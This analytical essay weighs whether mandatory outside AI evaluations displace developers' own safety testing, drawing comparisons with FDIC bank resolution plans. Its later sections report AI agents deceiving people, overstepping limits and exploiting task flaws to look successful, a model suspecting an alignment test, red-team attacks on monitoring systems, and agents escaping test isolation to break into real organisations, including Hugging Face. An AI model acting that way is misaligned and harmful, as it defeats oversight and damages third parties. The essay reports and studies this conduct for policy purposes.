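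The FDIC believes this strategy suits complicated companies, which may be why the groups converged on it. But it depends on the parent getting enough money to the right subsidiary in time. If something unforeseen prevented that, every plan could fail together. Most smaller companies with Dodd-Frank plans use a different strategy, in which the parent goes bankrupt and the FDIC takes over the bank.

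In 2019 the agencies put the largest American groups on a two-year cycle that alternates full plans with targeted ones, which cover capital, liquidity and topics the agencies choose. For the targeted plans due in 2025, the agencies wanted better internal checks on each group's ability to carry out its plan, more analysis of the official approvals it would need, and more backup ways to raise money. Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar* finds that the groups responded in largely similar ways. They strengthened independent review of their plans and ran exercises to show that they could speed up asset sales, delay less important payments and draw on backup funding.

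Such exercises are better evidence of change than a written plan because they require working systems and capable staff. But they show that a bank can do what the agencies asked, not that it found a problem the agencies had missed. Evidence that a bank has simplified its legal structure also needs careful interpretation. Wells Fargo had to improve its work on subsidiaries before the agencies lifted its penalties, but a bank can close a hundred dormant subsidiaries without making any of its businesses easier to sell.

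In May 2026 the FDIC and Federal Reserve Board reported no shortcomings in the 2025 plans of the eight largest American groups or of 56 foreign ones. Their joint release, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026), adds that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had fixed the weaknesses in how their 2023 plans handled derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other prices. According to Mondaq, the agencies had found shortcomings in at least some of the American groups' plans in every earlier round.

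This clean result could reflect better plans or more lenient reviewers. The repairs to the derivatives plans favour the first explanation, since reviewers had identified those weaknesses in an earlier round. But the 2026 reviewers also decided whether the repairs were good enough. According to Mondaq, supervisors now have fewer resources and gave much less direction than usual for the full plans due in 2027. They largely left banks to examine their own capabilities, which may mean less comparison with common practice and more attention to each firm. If so, the 2027 plans will better show what banks write about themselves when regulators prescribe less.

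### Hours per plan

The FDIC has to estimate how much staff time its rule on resolution plans for insured banks takes, and its 2024 estimates are large. They don't cover the separate Dodd-Frank plans.

| Type of plan under the 2024 rule | Hours per plan | Staff-years, at 2,000 hours | Labour cost, at the FDIC's $118.14 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update by a bank in one of the largest American groups | 89,216 | 45 | $10.5 million |
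| Update by another bank with at least $100 billion in assets | 18,101 | 9 | $2.1 million |
| First plan by a bank with at least $100 billion | 16,000 | 8 | $1.9 million |

The FDIC calculated these averages for updates by assuming that work rises in proportion to a bank's assets, not by timing anyone's work. It used 72 hours per billion dollars for the largest groups' banks and 73 for the others. The nine banks in the largest groups had $11,152 billion in total assets, an average of about $1,239 billion, which gives 89,216 hours per bank. The estimates include meetings with the FDIC and tests of the bank's capabilities. Two commenters thought the cost estimates were too low, and one of them pointed out that the estimates omit outside lawyers, accountants and risk specialists. Another commenter found the hours reasonable and the cost far below that of a bank failure.

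Across all the banks, the estimate comes to 589,737 hours a year, or about 295 full-time staff. The FDIC put the added cost of the 2024 rule at $46 million a year, about 0.01% of the banks' non-interest spending. Staff time could matter more for displacement, because the FDIC assumes that financial analysts, among whom it counts risk management specialists, do most of the work. They might otherwise be studying the bank's own risks.

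Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, made a version of this complaint in a January 2026 speech. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Gould suggests easing bank resolution planning requirements* (2026), he said banks could have spent the resources on providing financial services safely instead of "working on how to fail". He also thought the FDIC should have been improving its own ability to sell failed banks rather than evaluating plans. But Gould sits on the FDIC's board and also opposes the rule on legal grounds, and in the reported speech he gave no example of risk work that a bank gave up.

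### What happened in 2023

Three American banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets, failed in the spring of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on March 10 and Signature Bank on March 12, after depositors whose money was above the insurance limit withdrew it at unprecedented speed. First Republic Bank followed less than two months later.

Signature had never filed a plan, since its first was due that June. SVB and First Republic had filed theirs only a few months before they failed, and the FDIC had not finished reviewing either. The agency says it lacked important information for marketing SVB and Signature to buyers. Since SVB had filed a plan, either the plan did not contain that information or FDIC staff had not extracted it in time.

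Both are possible, and the FDIC would be partly responsible for either. It had suspended the requirement for all banks in 2018, and it lifted the suspension for those with at least $100 billion in assets only in January 2021. The first new plans arrived in December 2022, and the FDIC had let banks omit some of the usual content. SVB's failure is therefore a poor test of what a complete plan, reviewed over several rounds, could have done, though it is better evidence that a plan may be of little use until someone has finished reading it.

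First Republic's case suggests that having time to find a buyer mattered more than having a resolution plan. The bank met withdrawals for several weeks, so the FDIC could look for bidders before it failed and then sell all of it to one buyer. With SVB and Signature, the FDIC had to set up bridge banks and look for buyers afterwards. SVB and First Republic both had unreviewed plans on file, so the plans can't explain why First Republic was sold so much more quickly than SVB.

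Credit Suisse failed the same March. The Swiss authorities chose not to carry out the resolution they had prepared and instead arranged a takeover by UBS, with a government guarantee that Rappaport and Vrbaski put at 9 billion Swiss francs. In Switzerland the regulator writes the resolution plan for the whole group, although the bank supplies information and writes an emergency plan for its Swiss business. The case is therefore weaker evidence about documents written by firms than about governments, which may prefer a merger to an untried procedure however good the plan is.

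*How to ensure the next Credit Suisse fails 'well'* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that regulators planned changes after critics complained that authorities had ignored living wills in earlier collapses. The Bank of England had a somewhat better experience with its own "playbooks" when SVB's British subsidiary failed. No public money was lost, but *The evolution of the Bank's approach to resolution* (Ramsden) says the main lesson was that such plans need to be flexible.

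### What banks would no longer have to write

The failures led regulators to opposite conclusions. Fernando Restoy of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, thought they showed that more banks should have plans. In *Post-turmoil bank failure management*, he argued that the requirement should cover every bank whose failure could hurt the financial system. The FDIC moved in that direction in 2024, when it asked banks with at least $100 billion in assets for a full strategy, from failure to final sale.

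Under new leadership, the FDIC then loosened its requirements. In April 2025 it began to excuse banks from what it called "speculative analysis", the ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026) reported. In June 2026 its board proposed dropping more than half of the required content, a change described in Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026).

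| Feature | 2024 rule, before later waivers | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | At least $50 billion in assets (48 banks in 2026) | At least $100 billion (32 banks) |
| Frequency | Every two years for banks in the largest American groups; every three years for others, with shorter updates in between | Every three years, with notice of material changes |
| Failure scenario, strategy and valuation | Required from banks with at least $100 billion | Dropped |
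| Ties to the parent and affiliates | The bank identifies obstacles to separation and ways to reduce them | The bank describes its daily reliance on affiliates |
| Any other material factor that may impede resolution | Required | Dropped |
| Map of computer systems and daily processing cut-off times | Not specifically required | Required |
| FDIC review | Whether the plan is credible, with possible enforcement | Whether the submission meets the requirements |

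The FDIC expects this to halve the hours needed for each submission. It has also exempted all currently covered banks from filing in 2027, so most of this work will stop for a year whether or not the proposal becomes final.

Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, is the main defender of the cuts. The ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026) reported that he objects to lengthy narratives and wants the information the agency would need to carry out a sale. He had argued in April 2023 that the FDIC and potential buyers, not the bank itself planning in calmer times, decide how to sell a failed regional bank. American Banker's opinion article *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness not paperwork* argues that officials prepare less well for a real failure when they concentrate on ever more complicated plans.

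Bautzer (2026) disagrees in *Why watering down resolution plans is a bad idea*, on the principle that bank failures are inevitable but banking crises are not. Some people in the industry also told Risk.net that regulators would have less information and that it would be more out of date (*FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering*). The worry about outdated information is reasonable, because most banks with at least $100 billion in assets now have to update their information every year. Raising the size threshold matters less, because all three banks that failed in 2023 were above $100 billion, and only three of the 12 smaller banks covered in 2024 had ever filed a plan.

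Hill is probably right about hypothetical sales. A bank can't know today who will be able and willing to buy it in three years. But it may know about obstacles that a standard form would miss. Suppose its loan department relies on software that an affiliate leases, and the supplier can cancel the lease if the bank fails. A map of computer systems would show the software but perhaps not the cancellation clause. The FDIC would be more likely to learn about the clause from the questions it proposes to drop, about obstacles to separation and anything else that might impede a resolution.

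The new items on the form show how a regulator learns without such questions. Several come from problems the FDIC encountered in the 2023 failures. A standard form can improve this way, but only after someone has run into the problem.

A separate FDIC proposal would also change banks' incentives, by adjusting a bank's deposit insurance charges according to whether it can quickly fill a "virtual data room", an online store of documents for possible buyers. Fast access to data would have helped in March 2023, and it is easy for the FDIC to measure. But a bank rewarded for speed but not for analysing its own obstacles is in much the same position as the factory workers with a bonus for output, and may neglect the analysis.

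Banks had complained that the FDIC's judgement of whether a plan was credible was subjective. The agencies disagreed about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in 2016, which suggests the complaint had some merit. Checking only that every required item is present would be more predictable, but a bank could more easily pass with a plan that left out its worst problem, as an AI developer might with a vague safety framework. Wells Fargo had to rework its shared services and its subsidiaries because reviewers judged the substance of its plan.

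## How many people test AI models, and what an outside evaluation costs them

The FDIC could roughly estimate how many hours a bank spends on a resolution plan, but there seems to be no such estimate of the time an AI developer's staff spend on an outside evaluation. This makes it hard to say how much displacement to expect, because the argument for displacement assumes that few people can evaluate models and that outside evaluations take up much of the time of those who work for developers. The available staff numbers support the first assumption. The second is plausible, but the evidence for it mostly concerns what developers have to supply, not how long that takes them.

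### The outside evaluators and where they come from

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. It has worked with most of the leading developers, but had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026 (CNBC, 2026). In its November *Progress Report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The commitments may cover several years, so its annual budget has probably not grown fivefold. But METR raised far more than it had sought, and hiring good people may now be harder for it than funding their salaries.

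Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning covertly work against their developers' intentions. It hired five full-time staff in the second half of 2024, according to its *18 Month Update* (2024). In May 2026 its new San Francisco office had three people, and Apollo hoped to have more than ten there by the end of the year (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Its total staff is less clear. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, CNBC reported, and raised $40 million. But people who can test how well a model does a particular office job can't necessarily test whether it could help make a pathogen.

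No comparable figures exist for how many people evaluate models at the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the EU AI Office. Adding the governments' staff to the evaluators' would also count some people twice, because these bodies rely partly on the same small organisations. METR receives donations from the UK institute and has a contract to advise the EU AI Office. A consortium that includes the nonprofit SecureBio won a three-year contract to supply the European Commission with biological evaluations, among other work. In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI, a data-labelling company, as the first outside evaluator to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

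Developers have disclosed even less. The leading ones employ thousands of people but don't seem to publish how many test models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a film's claim that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on AI safety. The second number looks too low, since METR alone could account for nearly a quarter of it. It also doesn't separate evaluators from other safety researchers.

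Outside evaluators are scarce. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That is more than 12% of METR's full-time staff. The chairs of the EU Code expected it to cover five to fifteen providers. If each wanted a team of that size, they would need between 30 and 90 people in total. No rule requires teams that large, but covering all four of the Code's named risks could take more people, since METR specialises in only one of them, loss of control.

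More staff has not meant more tests of individual models, either. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six reports from 2025 on model evaluations done in partnership with developers and two from 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. (The list omits a METR evaluation of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI mentions.) METR spent much of the year on other work. According to its *Updates*, it reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports four times and attacked the monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing one model at release. Apollo has also made evaluations its second priority, behind research on how scheming arises, because it can't predict from tests of today's models what the next generation will do.

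A law requiring an outside test before every release could displace work at the evaluators as well as at the developers. METR might have to postpone the kind of assessment it considers most useful in order to run the kind the law requires.

Where new evaluators come from matters as much as how many there are. When a tester leaves OpenAI for an outside evaluator, the total number of testers stays the same and OpenAI's own testing is weaker, whereas hiring a new graduate increases the total. METR says its recent hires included infrastructure contractors it took on full time and people from top PhD programmes. This suggests it did not grow mainly by hiring developers' testers, although METR gives only examples.

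People move between AI developers and outside evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is now the first independent "mission director" of Apollo Research (2026). Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, worry about evaluators who still hold shares in a former employer or who later take a job at a company they assessed. An acquisition could move a whole team at once. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, for more than $5 billion, according to a report relayed by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire turned OpenAI down and is now one of its embedded evaluators.

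### What a developer's staff have to do

A developer's work starts before outside evaluators see a model. Lawyers and managers have to agree on what the evaluators may examine and publish, and Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. Security staff have to vet the evaluators and their systems, which attackers may target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic also had to provide the METR team working there with hardware, office space and accounts that gave access to internal systems but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

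Engineers then have to prepare the model, sometimes in more than one version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of a launch candidate and a "railfree" variant. Evaluators also need help with elicitation. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it gives them specific guidance on this and supplies the model's written reasoning where they need it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the embedded evaluators who started work with OpenAI in November 2026 can also ask for saved copies of models from training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and discussions with the researchers responsible.

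During the evaluation, the developer's staff answer questions. For GPT-5, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist" that made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August. Afterwards, the developer's staff check facts and decide what to keep confidential. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI staff may therefore have the unusual task of investigating each such claim before attesting to it.

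Several outside groups may need all this for the same model. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about outside tests of o3, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. The five can share some documents, but they will ask different questions.

In most cases, nobody has published how many hours the developer spent on an outside evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, thanks staff at each company for "substantial effort" but does not quantify it. The evaluators' time is somewhat better documented.

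| Outside work | Outside staff | Time stated | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems, early 2026 | 1 | Three weeks | METR |
| Attack on OpenAI's monitoring systems, 2026 | 2 | Three weeks | METR |
| Assessment of four developers' internal AI use | Not stated | One-month assessment window | METR |
| Apollo team inside OpenAI | 6 | Four months | thezvi |
| Transluce review of OpenAI's alignment tests | Not stated | Six weeks | thezvi |
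| METR team inside Anthropic | 6 | Not stated | Reuters |

The available figures don't show how much help outside evaluators need from a developer's staff for each hour they work. Apollo's team will put in about 104 person-weeks if all six work full time for four months. If they need one hour of help for every ten hours of their own work, OpenAI loses about 10 person-weeks. If they need one hour for every three, which is also possible, it loses about 35. For a developer that would otherwise have 100 person-weeks for testing in that period, as in the earlier example, losing 10 would be a nuisance, but losing 35 would be serious.

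Whether these hours come out of OpenAI's own safety testing depends partly on which staff spend them. Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their safeguards, so many of its questions will probably go to the people who trained the models, and model training could be the work that suffers. Transluce, a research nonprofit, is examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, so it will need the people who built those tests. Its review is therefore more likely to displace OpenAI's own testing, though it is also the one from which those people are most likely to learn what they have missed.

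Developers generally describe outside evaluations as an addition to their own testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, says that internal teams carry out the main assessments of capabilities and safeguards and that third parties can complement those assessments. If so, helping outside evaluators adds to the staff's workload.

### Four working days

SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more clearly short of time than of people. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the model's release, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio cut the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary, and the EU Code gives the same figure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities,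 told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

With twice as many biologists, SecureBio could have run more tests at the same time, but some steps have to happen in order. If a model fails a task, someone has to find out whether the task was broken, the model refused, or the model lacked the ability, and only then decide what to try next.

Releases now come so quickly that these evaluations can overlap. METR dates its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to November 19, 2025, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments of OpenAI models on December 11, 2025, and February 5, 2026. If the reports came out with the models, the releases were 22 and then 56 days apart. Twenty business days take up 28 calendar days, so if each model had a full-length evaluation before release, the second evaluation would have started before the first model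 was out. A developer can manage this if it has enough people to support both. If the same few engineers have to support every evaluation, they have no time between overlapping ones to return to their own tests.

Apollo also had models from two developers to report on that February 5, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. It declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The shared date shows how little control an evaluator has over when its work arrives, though not that Apollo was short of staff.

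METR's assessment of the four developers avoided this because it wasn't tied to a release. The assessment window closed on March 16, 2026, and METR published the report on May 19, about nine weeks later, without delaying any product launch. A developer can also plan for such an assessment months ahead and avoid its testers' busiest weeks. But a dangerous model could be released between assessments.

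### How much of the work AI agents can do

AI agents already do some of this work, and they can review more material than any human team could. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block exchanges about biological weapons had been off for 11 months on platforms used by outside contractors. An internal setting had disabled both the filters and the records of their alerts, so a test of the public model would have missed the problem. The contractors had produced about 133 million exchanges, and Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check them all, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA*. The model flagged 1,197, most of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attacks on the safeguards. People read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly worrying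 misuse.

Reading all 133 million exchanges at one minute each would have taken more than 1,100 staff-years. People who read only the flagged exchanges could catch false alarms, but they would not find harmful exchanges that Sonnet 5 had missed.

Agents can also build parts of a test. When the UK AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a way around them, then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build software that applied the method across long conversations. OpenAI's playbook describes this as a way to measure what a determined attacker could do. METR has used AI to read GPT-5's reasoning for signs of cheating or deliberate underperformance. It has also released its platform for running large-scale evaluations, and at least one government unit uses that platform.

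This division of labour fits what METR found about agents in early 2026. The agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if the result was easy to check, but they did much worse at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary. Newer models may have improved at both. For now, writing the code for a test seems much easier to automate than deciding which test would reveal something new about a particular model.

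Someone also has to judge whether a result means what it seems to. METR's first scores for GPT-5.4 implied that it could do tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the apparent successes and removed those where the model had exploited a flaw in the task, the estimate fell to about six hours. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on purpose. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. A scoring program can't determine whether that makes the good result less reassuring.

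Using an agent from the company under review raises a further problem of independence. Anthropic asked its own Claude Mythos 5 to review a section of the same risk report about the danger of misaligned models, with access to internal messages, confidential documents and source code. The model took 24 minutes and judged the section honest and broadly accurate, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported, because a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly. An outsider without such access would struggle to make this useful, specific finding. Yet a model's opinion of a report about models like itself can't count as independent. METR also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. An agent told to write a difficult test might do the same.

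Even very good agents could increase a team's output only up to a limit. Suppose a team spends 60% of its time building and running tests and 40% choosing them and checking the results. If agents did all the building and running without taking any staff time, the team could do at most two and a half times as many evaluations, unless agents also helped with choosing and checking. That would still be a large gain for a developer worried about displacement. The gain would be smaller for tests that depend most on inside knowledge, because choosing them is the hard part.

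### People, time, computing power and access

Evaluators who say they can't test a model properly may lack several things, and money helps with only some of them. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They estimate that each top company would pay $10 million to $50 million. The fund would make evaluators more independent, and over several years it could train many more of them. In the first year, however, it would compete for people who already have the skills, including developers' own testers.

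Recruiting from other fields avoids part of this problem. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture is using staff from Faculty, its specialist AI business. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but it isn't clear how much of that will pay for evaluators. Sharing tests also helps. The US institute's arrangement with Scale AI was meant to let a developer test a model once and show the result to several governments, which would save everyone time but make the tests more alike.

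Computing power is easier to supply. In a cyber test by the UK institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. As an illustration, if tokens cost $10 per million and an evaluator ran 50 tasks ten times each, using the full allowance every time, the bill would rise from $50,000 to $500,000. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but a developer can provide free use of its models without taking engineers away from testing. METR accepts free access from developers but no payment, and acknowledges that this access gives it an incentive to keep relations cordial.

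More people and computing power are of little use to an evaluator who isn't allowed to see the relevant records. According to thezvi, OpenAI's embedded evaluators have no access to its internal messaging system and can speak only to certain employees. These limits may be meant to protect secrets and staff time, but they could end up taking more staff time, because an evaluator who can search old messages for the reason a test was dropped doesn't have to ask the engineer who dropped it. On the other hand, six people reading everything might have many more questions.

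To get around part of the access problem, Google let AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, test a Gemini model without AVERI seeing the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or Google seeing the questions. Both sides approved the code before the encrypted questions and the weights went into a sealed computing environment at Google, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google's engineers could probably reuse much of that set-up for the next evaluator. However, it suits a fixed list of questions and would be much less useful for finding out how a model was trained.

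## What happened when outside evaluators worked with AI developers

Since the start of 2025, outside evaluators have tested new models, reviewed developers' safety reports, investigated an attack and worked in developers' offices. Developers nearly always agreed to this without a law requiring it. A developer that volunteers can choose its evaluators, limit what they examine and delay their work while its own testers are busy, so it should lose less of its own testing than one that faces a legal deadline. If voluntary work displaced internal tests anyway, a mandate would probably displace more, but a mandate might displace tests even if voluntary work didn't.

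Any benefits of voluntary evaluations may not carry over to required ones, because a developer that invites outsiders in probably wants to learn from them. Public accounts of these evaluations may also be too favorable to developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they have to be careful so that companies will let them back in.

### Outside testing before and after the EU Code

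System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are the obvious place to look for a change. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, three months before the EU published its Code. It gave five outside groups early saved copies of the model and the final launch candidates, and told the Future of Life Institute that the groups' work added a layer of validation for key risks. For GPT-5, released a month after the Code, outside groups' tests covered long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, planning laboratory work, and cyberattacks. OpenAI describes these tests as a supplement to its own tests under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks.

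OpenAI described the split between its own testing and outside testing in much the same way before and after the Code. That is weak evidence that outside tests did not displace its own, since a company could keep calling outside tests a supplement while doing less of the testing itself.

The time outside evaluators get doesn't seem to have grown much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A year later, SecureBio had four working days with GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of the Code's usual minimum. Charnock and colleagues expect longer evaluations to take more of developers' resources, partly because employees have to oversee them. We therefore can't infer much from these short evaluations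 about how much of its own testing a developer would lose if it had to support outsiders for a month.

The kind of outside work has changed more clearly. METR lists seven model evaluations that it did in partnership with developers in the 15 months before the Code came out, and it did five in the 15 months after, counting GPT-5.4. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR also published eight reviews of developers' own safety reports, test methods or monitoring systems. Its publication record contains no earlier reviews of this kind.

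A review of a developer's own tests can't displace those tests, because the reviewer would have nothing to review if the developer stopped testing. The developer might still concentrate on the tests it expects reviewers to read, which is the problem of managers' attention again.

Counting the tests in a developer's system cards would not settle the question, because too much else changed between 2025 and 2026. Models became stronger, and a model that can work alone for many hours needs tests that nobody would have run on o3. After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, every developer had reason to test its agents more. Reports can also get longer without any new testing. Suppose a developer's card listed 20 of its own tests in early 2025 and 35 in late 2026. If ten of the new tests dealt with new abilities and five with recent incidents, the Code caused none of the increase. The developer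 might also have dropped five other tests to make time for outside evaluators, and readers could not tell that from the card.

Findings that only one side made are more informative than counts. Anthropic itself found the disabled filters on its contractors' platforms. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents that Anthropic had not found. Both kinds of testing were useful in these cases, but neither case shows whether more of one kind led to less of the other.

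The evidence on what developers promise is somewhat better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, which is the part of a developer's own testing that a fixed outside test is least able to replace. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without a clear justification.

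That is roughly what we would see if companies were promising less to avoid trouble with auditors. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. But California's law dates only from late 2025, so it can't explain earlier revisions, and the Illinois audits have not begun. Stelling and colleagues also caution that written commitments may not match what companies do.

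None of this is a before-and-after study of a developer's own testing. Such a study would need lists of the developer's internal tests from before and after the requirement, including any that were dropped, and ideally a comparison with a similar developer that faced no new requirement.

### Flaws that outsiders found

The best-documented case of outside testing helping a developer's own safety work comes from Anthropic. Early in 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR (2026) reported several new weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. None of them seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise also produced records of covert attacks and a small set of test problems, which METR expects Anthropic to use to improve its monitoring.

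This is an example of crowding in, since the outside evaluator left material for further internal tests. How much Anthropic has used that material is not public. The exercise was small and wasn't tied to a product launch. A compulsory test in the last weeks before a release might have found the same weaknesses but displaced more of the developer's own testing.

In October 2025, METR also published its recommendations for OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, a pair of models anyone can download, together with OpenAI's follow-up. Such advice can improve a developer's own tests without requiring the developer to support a separate outside test.

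Government tests have a more mixed record. Some led to the repairs that *Frontier AI Auditing* cites, but the first joint test by the British and American institutes, in November 2024, led to no announced repair. The institutes got an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The American institute considered this consistent with what researchers already knew, and Anthropic welcomed the test in a statement that didn't mention a fix. A developer learns little from an outside finding it already expected and has little reason to design new tests in response.

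METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how much staff time outside reviews take from a developer. For the first review, in 2025, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. For a review in 2026, METR drew on answers to more than two dozen questions about specific passages. If each answer took two hours, Anthropic spent about 50 hours on them, or a little more than one staff-week. That is little time for a company of Anthropic's size, though interviews with key employees take time from people who are hard to replace.

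METR also received a draft of an internal review of the same report, so Anthropic was still checking its own work rather than leaving that to METR.

### Anthropic's halt to outside cyber evaluations

Problems during outside tests can lead a developer to stop the testing. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured outside cyber evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. In a post on August 31, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

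This case doesn't fit any of the usual routes to displacement. The halt reduced outside testing, and the engineers came from product work. Nothing in Anthropic's announcements suggests that it cut its own cyber tests to make room for outside ones. The transfer isn't quite crowding in either, because securing a company's systems is different from testing its models. But it may have helped later tests, since both Anthropic and outside evaluators need test environments that a model can't escape.

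Anthropic moved 150 people, more than three times as many as METR employs. Its managers could quickly find engineers for a problem they considered urgent, which suggests that companies' priorities cause part of the shortage of safety staff. But a product engineer who can repair a test environment may not know how to design a test for biological weapons or manipulation, so the transfer would not have removed the shortage of evaluators.

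The accident apparently displaced little of Anthropic's own testing, but it could have displaced a good deal if the law had required an outside cyber evaluation before each release. Anthropic could halt the evaluations because it had agreed to them voluntarily. Under a mandate, it would have had to delay its next model, get an exemption or repair the set-up against a deadline. To meet the deadline, it would probably have called on the people who understood cyber tests best, including some who would have been running Anthropic's own tests.

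### Six days inside OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which drew more attention to outside evaluators than any other incident, also began as a test. OpenAI later let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine its internal records.

The three investigators initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In late August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

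Three people could not read all that material in the time they had, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. METR's account of the attack is therefore incomplete, though still valuable, and the investigators may have missed things that OpenAI's engineers would have recognised.

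The review took time from people who did OpenAI's own safety work. OpenAI's main technical contact for METR was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, and at least one of his colleagues also worked on the investigation. Most of the lost time was probably due to the attack, which OpenAI would have had to investigate even without the review. The review added only the time that staff spent explaining things to METR, and OpenAI hasn't published how much time that was.

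OpenAI's own checks seem to have increased afterwards. By October it had spent months reviewing what its agents had done and notifying the organisations they had affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In November California sued the company, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. The attack gave OpenAI strong reason to look harder at its agents, with or without METR. Outside scrutiny may have added to the pressure, but it and the attack came too close together to separate their effects.

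### The promise of employee-level access

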